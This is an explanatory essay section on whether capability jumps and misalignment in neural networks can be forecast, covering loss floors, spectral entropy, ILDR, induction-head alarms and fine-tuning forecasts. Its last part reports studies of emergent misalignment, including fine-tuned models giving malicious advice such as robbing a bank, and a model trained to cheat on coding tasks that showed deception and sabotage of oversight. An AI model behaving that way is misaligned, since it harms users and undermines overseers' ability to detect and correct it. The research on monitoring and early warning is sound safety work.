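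Average loss over all tokens is also a poor measure of any one ability. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 4% to 80%. The loss on those tokens falls by 3, but the average falls by only 0.0003. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. That difference is about a hundred times the fall in average loss from the example skill, so it could come from a hundred such skills, slightly better predictions of very common words, or a mixture. Researchers who measured loss across 546 kinds of English text and code found that the most frequent strings dominate the loss.

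Some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows how low it is. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the challenges, along with the difficulty of connecting loss to practical tests. If the floor for OpenAI's data is 0.40, the fall from 0.76 to 0.73 removed about 8% of the loss that models could still remove. If the floor is 0.70, the same fall removed half of it. Both floors are consistent with the published curve, but they suggest quite different amounts left to learn.

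A steep fall in loss is therefore a good reason to test a model more widely, including for abilities that earlier models lacked, but it doesn't show which abilities to test for. Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, and that current tests may not cover them. Because his prediction is specific only about the loss, almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it. The idea would be tested much better if someone named the abilities, and the scores that would count as having them, before a model reaches that loss. There may not be much time to do this. If the loss kept falling at METR's estimated rate for 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, it would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

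## Can an internal measurement warn of a sudden change before it happens?

Average loss cannot show which ability is about to appear. A measurement taken inside the network might, but to be useful as a warning it has to meet conditions that an explanation after the event does not:

- Someone can compute it during training, without first taking apart the finished network.
- It changes before the behaviour does, by a margin known in advance.
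- It stays quiet in runs where no jump follows.
- It does better than cheap alternatives such as the weight norm, the training loss or test accuracy itself.
- It works on tasks and networks other than the ones used to tune it.

When sudden jumps are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a developer monitors 100 abilities, one of which is about to jump. A measure that catches every real jump and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other abilities will raise about six alarms, about five of them false.

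The original versions of restricted and excluded loss fail the first condition because they use frequencies found in the trained network. Two measures proposed in 2026 avoid this problem.

### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how widely a network spreads its activations. They take the activations just before the output layer for 512 training examples and find the independent directions in which these vary. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation in direction $k$, and there are $d$ directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

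$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln d}.$$

Normalized spectral entropy is 1 if all directions vary equally and 0 if only one varies. In a transformer with 128 directions learning addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the network grokked. This is like going from an even spread over 44 directions to an even spread over 19.

In all ten runs, the entropy dropped quickly (by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps) before the network grokked. On average, the drop preceded grokking by 1,020 steps, and grokking came at step 14,360. However, Truong and colleagues date grokking to the step where test accuracy reaches 99%, so test accuracy may already have been rising when the entropy dropped.

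They also propose a fixed threshold of 0.609, the average entropy at the moment of grokking in the finished runs. Individual runs grokked at entropies between 0.584 and 0.654. A run at the upper end of this range reached 99% test accuracy while its entropy was still above the threshold, so the threshold could not have given a warning. This conflicts with their statement that the entropy crossed the threshold before grokking in every run.

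To forecast when a network will grok, they fitted the formula

$$\text{steps remaining} \approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

At an entropy of 0.70, the predicted time until grokking is about 4,700 more steps. The 95% margin of error is about 6,000 steps either way, so the network might grok at once or after more than 10,000 steps. The reported average error is only 4.1%, but that is for forecasts made just before grokking, when almost no steps remain.

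The entropy did do better than the weight norm. A formula using the entropy's distance from the threshold explained 51% of the variation in the remaining time, while a formula of the same type using the weight norm explained 7%. The alternatives tried did not use test loss or test accuracy.

An intervention gives some evidence that the entropy affects when grokking happens. The researchers kept the entropy high by mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example's. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average, or 8,300 when they also kept the weight norm on its usual course. But mixing also corrupts the activations that reach the output layer, which could itself slow learning, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out such side effects.

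False alarms are a more serious problem. In a plain MLP trained on addition modulo 41, the entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The MLP's activations had become concentrated, but not in the wave patterns that the addition algorithm needs. Checking for those patterns would have exposed the false alarm, but that requires already knowing the solution. The measure also missed jumps. All ten runs on a task of combining permutations grokked, but the measure gave an early alarm in only five. The networks learned this task faster, which left less time to detect a drop.

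### Distances between answers

The inter/intra-class distance ratio, or ILDR, measures how well a network separates examples with different answers. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, computes it from the activations $\phi(x)$ just before the output layer, using held-out examples. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation for examples whose answer is $c$, then

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'}\rVert^2 \text{ over pairs of answers}}{\text{average of } \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_c\rVert^2 \text{ within each answer}}.$$

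The ratio rises when examples with the same answer move closer together or examples with different answers move apart. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

Across eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy passed 95%, with an average lead of 950. The networks grokked at about step 5,100 on average. An alarm based on a 25% fall in the weight norm came 450 steps too late on average. The weight-norm alarm did much better in a single run on permutations, where it came 12,600 steps early, compared with 14,800 for the ILDR alarm.

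Test accuracy might have worked almost as well. In another experiment, Golwala stopped five runs 200 steps after the ILDR alarm. By then, their test accuracy was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, when guessing would give about 1%. An alarm set to go off at 5% test accuracy would have come at most 200 steps after the ILDR alarm in all five runs. ILDR needs labelled held-out examples, so anyone who can compute it can also measure test accuracy, which takes much less computation. Each ILDR measurement on 1,000 examples took about 25 times as long as a training step.

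The amount of training data also affects the warning. With 20% of the multiplication table, ILDR signalled grokking 3,400 steps early. With 40%, the signal came 500 steps late, and with 50% it coincided with grokking. Golwala attributes the lost warning to the shorter delay between memorising and generalising. But those networks grokked at about step 3,000, which is when the method takes its baseline, so it could not have warned of the jump.

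Golwala also changed the training when the alarm went off. Raising the learning rate or weight decay made grokking happen slightly earlier, and cutting weight decay to a tenth of its value delayed it from about step 5,600 to 16,300. But weight decay affects the delay in many grokking experiments, and Golwala did not make the same changes at other times for comparison. The tests included no networks that fail to generalise, so ILDR's false-alarm rate is unknown.

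### Testing warnings on networks that never improve

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested several warning signs on 466 grokking runs, including some that never generalised. For networks learning handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice, about 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms on networks that had settled on the wrong structure.

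This forecaster stopped working when the training method changed. It had learned to rely partly on the weight norm to avoid false alarms, but the norm did not follow its usual course in the new runs. A simpler measure of the network's representations still gave warning 4,400 to 16,400 steps ahead, but was more likely to give false alarms. A forecaster can seem reliable on familiar runs and still fail under a different training method.

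On modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. Networks that had built the right internal structure but were prevented from generalising showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their jumps. Howe also found a spectral measure that seemed to warn of the jump 34,200 steps ahead. On new runs it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be detecting mainly that someone had altered the training.

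### Forecasting induction heads

Howe had more success with induction heads by watching for the previous-token head they normally depend on. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. A model counted as having learned to copy repeated text when repetition lowered its loss by at least 2, which makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

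The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which models would learn first. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then forecast that each model would learn to copy 825 to 1,125 steps after its alarm. A forecaster who knew only when earlier models had learned would need an interval nearly six times as wide to cover them all. Howe fixed the rule in advance before testing it on new kinds of run:

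| Test | Models that learned within the forecast interval | False alarms on models that could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same setup | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not develop induction heads because they had only one layer or their training text contained no repetition.

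Howe also designed a language to defeat the rule. In this language, looking one token back helps to predict the next token even if the text never repeats. The alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn to copy. A component that normally precedes an ability can be misleading if it is also useful for something else. Howe fixed the false alarms by also requiring a small improvement in copying. The combined rule gave no false alarms and a median warning of 1,900 steps.

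The interval of about 1,000 steps also did not generalize to other training settings. Halving the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. The ratio of the two times was more stable, with models learning to copy at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. The revised rule predicts that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times that step, or between steps 5,550 and 6,800 for an alarm at step 5,000. It was right for all five models in a further test at a new learning rate.

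These experiments come closest to meeting all five conditions, but they cover only one ability in very small models and relied on years of earlier work on how induction heads form. Even for this ability, the warning depends on the task. In Reddy's network, attention to the previous token rose only when accuracy did, so it gave no advance warning.

In public checkpoints of larger models, the previous-token head also forms before copying appears, but these checkpoints cannot be used to test the forecasts. In Pythia models, the head had partly formed after about 1 billion tokens, when copying was still almost absent. By the next checkpoint, at about 2 billion tokens, copying had appeared in all five models Howe examined. In one OLMo-2 model, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens and copying had appeared by 21 billion, but there are no checkpoints in between, so it is unclear how long the warning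 lasted.

### Developmental stages

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a solution's weights have to be set, without knowing about a particular circuit. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide transformer training into developmental stages. Barez and colleagues report that the estimated coefficient changes at the same points in training as recognisable events inside the network, such as attention heads specialising.

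So far, researchers have matched these changes to events only after training. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happens, and its lead time and rate of false alarms are unknown. A stage boundary may also be hard to recognise as it happens, because a bend in a noisy curve is clear only after the curve has continued in its new direction for a while. Even a reliable boundary would not show which ability was about to appear.

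### Abilities that existing models lack

When an ability appears only in larger models, a developer cannot watch it form in smaller ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) bring it out in weaker models by fine-tuning them on the task. This method tests behaviour rather than taking an internal measurement, but it can reveal something that an ordinary test of the same model misses.

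They model a jump as a flat line followed by a steady rise. If $L$ is a model's pretraining loss, its accuracy is approximately

$$B + A\,\max(E-L,\,0),$$

where $B$ is the accuracy of guessing, $A$ is the steepness of the rise and $E$ is the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuning on more examples moves $E$ to a higher loss, so weaker models start to succeed. Snell and colleagues describe this shift by

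$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. They then extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to estimate when a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted these curves to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted $E$ was within 0.1 of the actual value. By leaving out the later checkpoints, they also tested how early the method would have worked:

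| Benchmark | How much more computation the first successful model needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA and CoLA (common sense and grammar) | About 2 times |

An error of 0.1 in the loss can be large in practice. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. The researchers predicted that models would begin to solve these problems at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. That loss corresponds to about 325 billion parameters on LLaMA 2's scaling curve, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model that large, so nobody could check the forecast.

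The method does not need a finished version of the larger model, so it is more useful for planning than most internal measures. But larger models did learn all four benchmarks, so the tests provide little evidence about false alarms. Snell and colleagues also compared different formulas on the same benchmarks they used to report the method's accuracy. Fine-tuning may be less effective for abilities that combine many skills, such as those an AI agent needs. The researchers do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change that was coming anyway or brings out an ability the model already had.

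A simpler approach is to let a small model try each problem many times. PassUntil, a method introduced in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2024), samples answers until one is correct and uses the number of attempts, which can be very large, to estimate the model's chance of success. It can therefore detect an improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000, and a forecaster can extend the trend.

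Hu and colleagues found consistent improvement in small models that ordinary tests had missed. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they predicted its score on a code-writing test with a deviation of 0.05%. But on some tasks, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, and the usual scaling formula did not fit. Forecasts based on small models are most likely to come too late for these tasks. Repeated sampling also helps little with multiple-choice questions, because random guessing often gives the right answer.

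Forecasts can extend much further once an ability has begun to appear. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of about two percentage points. But they fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points above guessing.

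Sampling can also help estimate rare harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a method that finds the prompts in a small sample that are most likely to produce a harmful answer, then uses the pattern among them to estimate the worst case over a set of prompts up to 1,000 times larger. The method predicts how a finished model will behave when used at a larger scale, not when a model in training will become dangerous.

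### Warning signs of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful in unexpected ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice can have the same effect. After researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

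Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the change from aligned to misaligned behaviour could be sharp, with a matching change inside the model. They fine-tuned models by adding a very small set of weights, equivalent to a single direction, and tracked how this direction changed during training. If $v_t$ stands for the added weights at step $t$, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

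$$v_{t+5}-v_t \quad\text{and}\quad v_{t-5}-v_t.$$

It is −1 while the weights keep moving in a straight line and rises towards 1 if they turn back.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce the match with behaviour. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The direction turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but misaligned answers did not rise at the same time. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so using it as a warning would have produced many false alarms.

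This failed replication is inconclusive, because Rao and colleagues compared the turn at step 200 with misalignment scores from a different run with many more added weights. They also studied mainly one model and one dataset. Another reason for caution is that a sudden change in behaviour can depend on superficial features of the training data. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to make the model behave well again, and more examples of risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. This resistance disappeared when Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to about the length of the risky ones.

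Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence of an early sign in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

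They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

This comparison is between separate models trained on different data. It shows that the feature can reveal a problem in the training data before behaviour tests do, but not that the feature rises earlier within a single training run. A model trained on 5% bad data might never become misaligned, even with more training on the same mixture, so it is unclear whether the feature's warning for that model should count as a false alarm.

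The feature seems to detect more than the standard test does. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. A fair comparison would use a test that samples many more answers, because an ordinary test can miss rare malicious replies.

Wang and colleagues found the feature by comparing ordinary GPT-4o with versions they already knew to be misaligned. When they repeated the search using only the fine-tuning data, the feature was still among the 100 whose activity had risen most, but someone would have to recognise which of those 100 mattered. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and strengthening a single feature made as many as 62%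 of answers misaligned. This suggests that the mechanism also exists in models other than GPT-4o, but it does not show how much warning the features would give.

Barez and colleagues describe work on another method, which does not need a misaligned model for comparison. It uses persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that researchers can find from a written description of a trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Movement along such a direction during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the trait. Before fine-tuning begins, researchers can also use the direction to identify training examples likely to cause the trait. Because they have to name the trait first, this method would not warn them about a kind of misbehaviour nobody had thought to describe.
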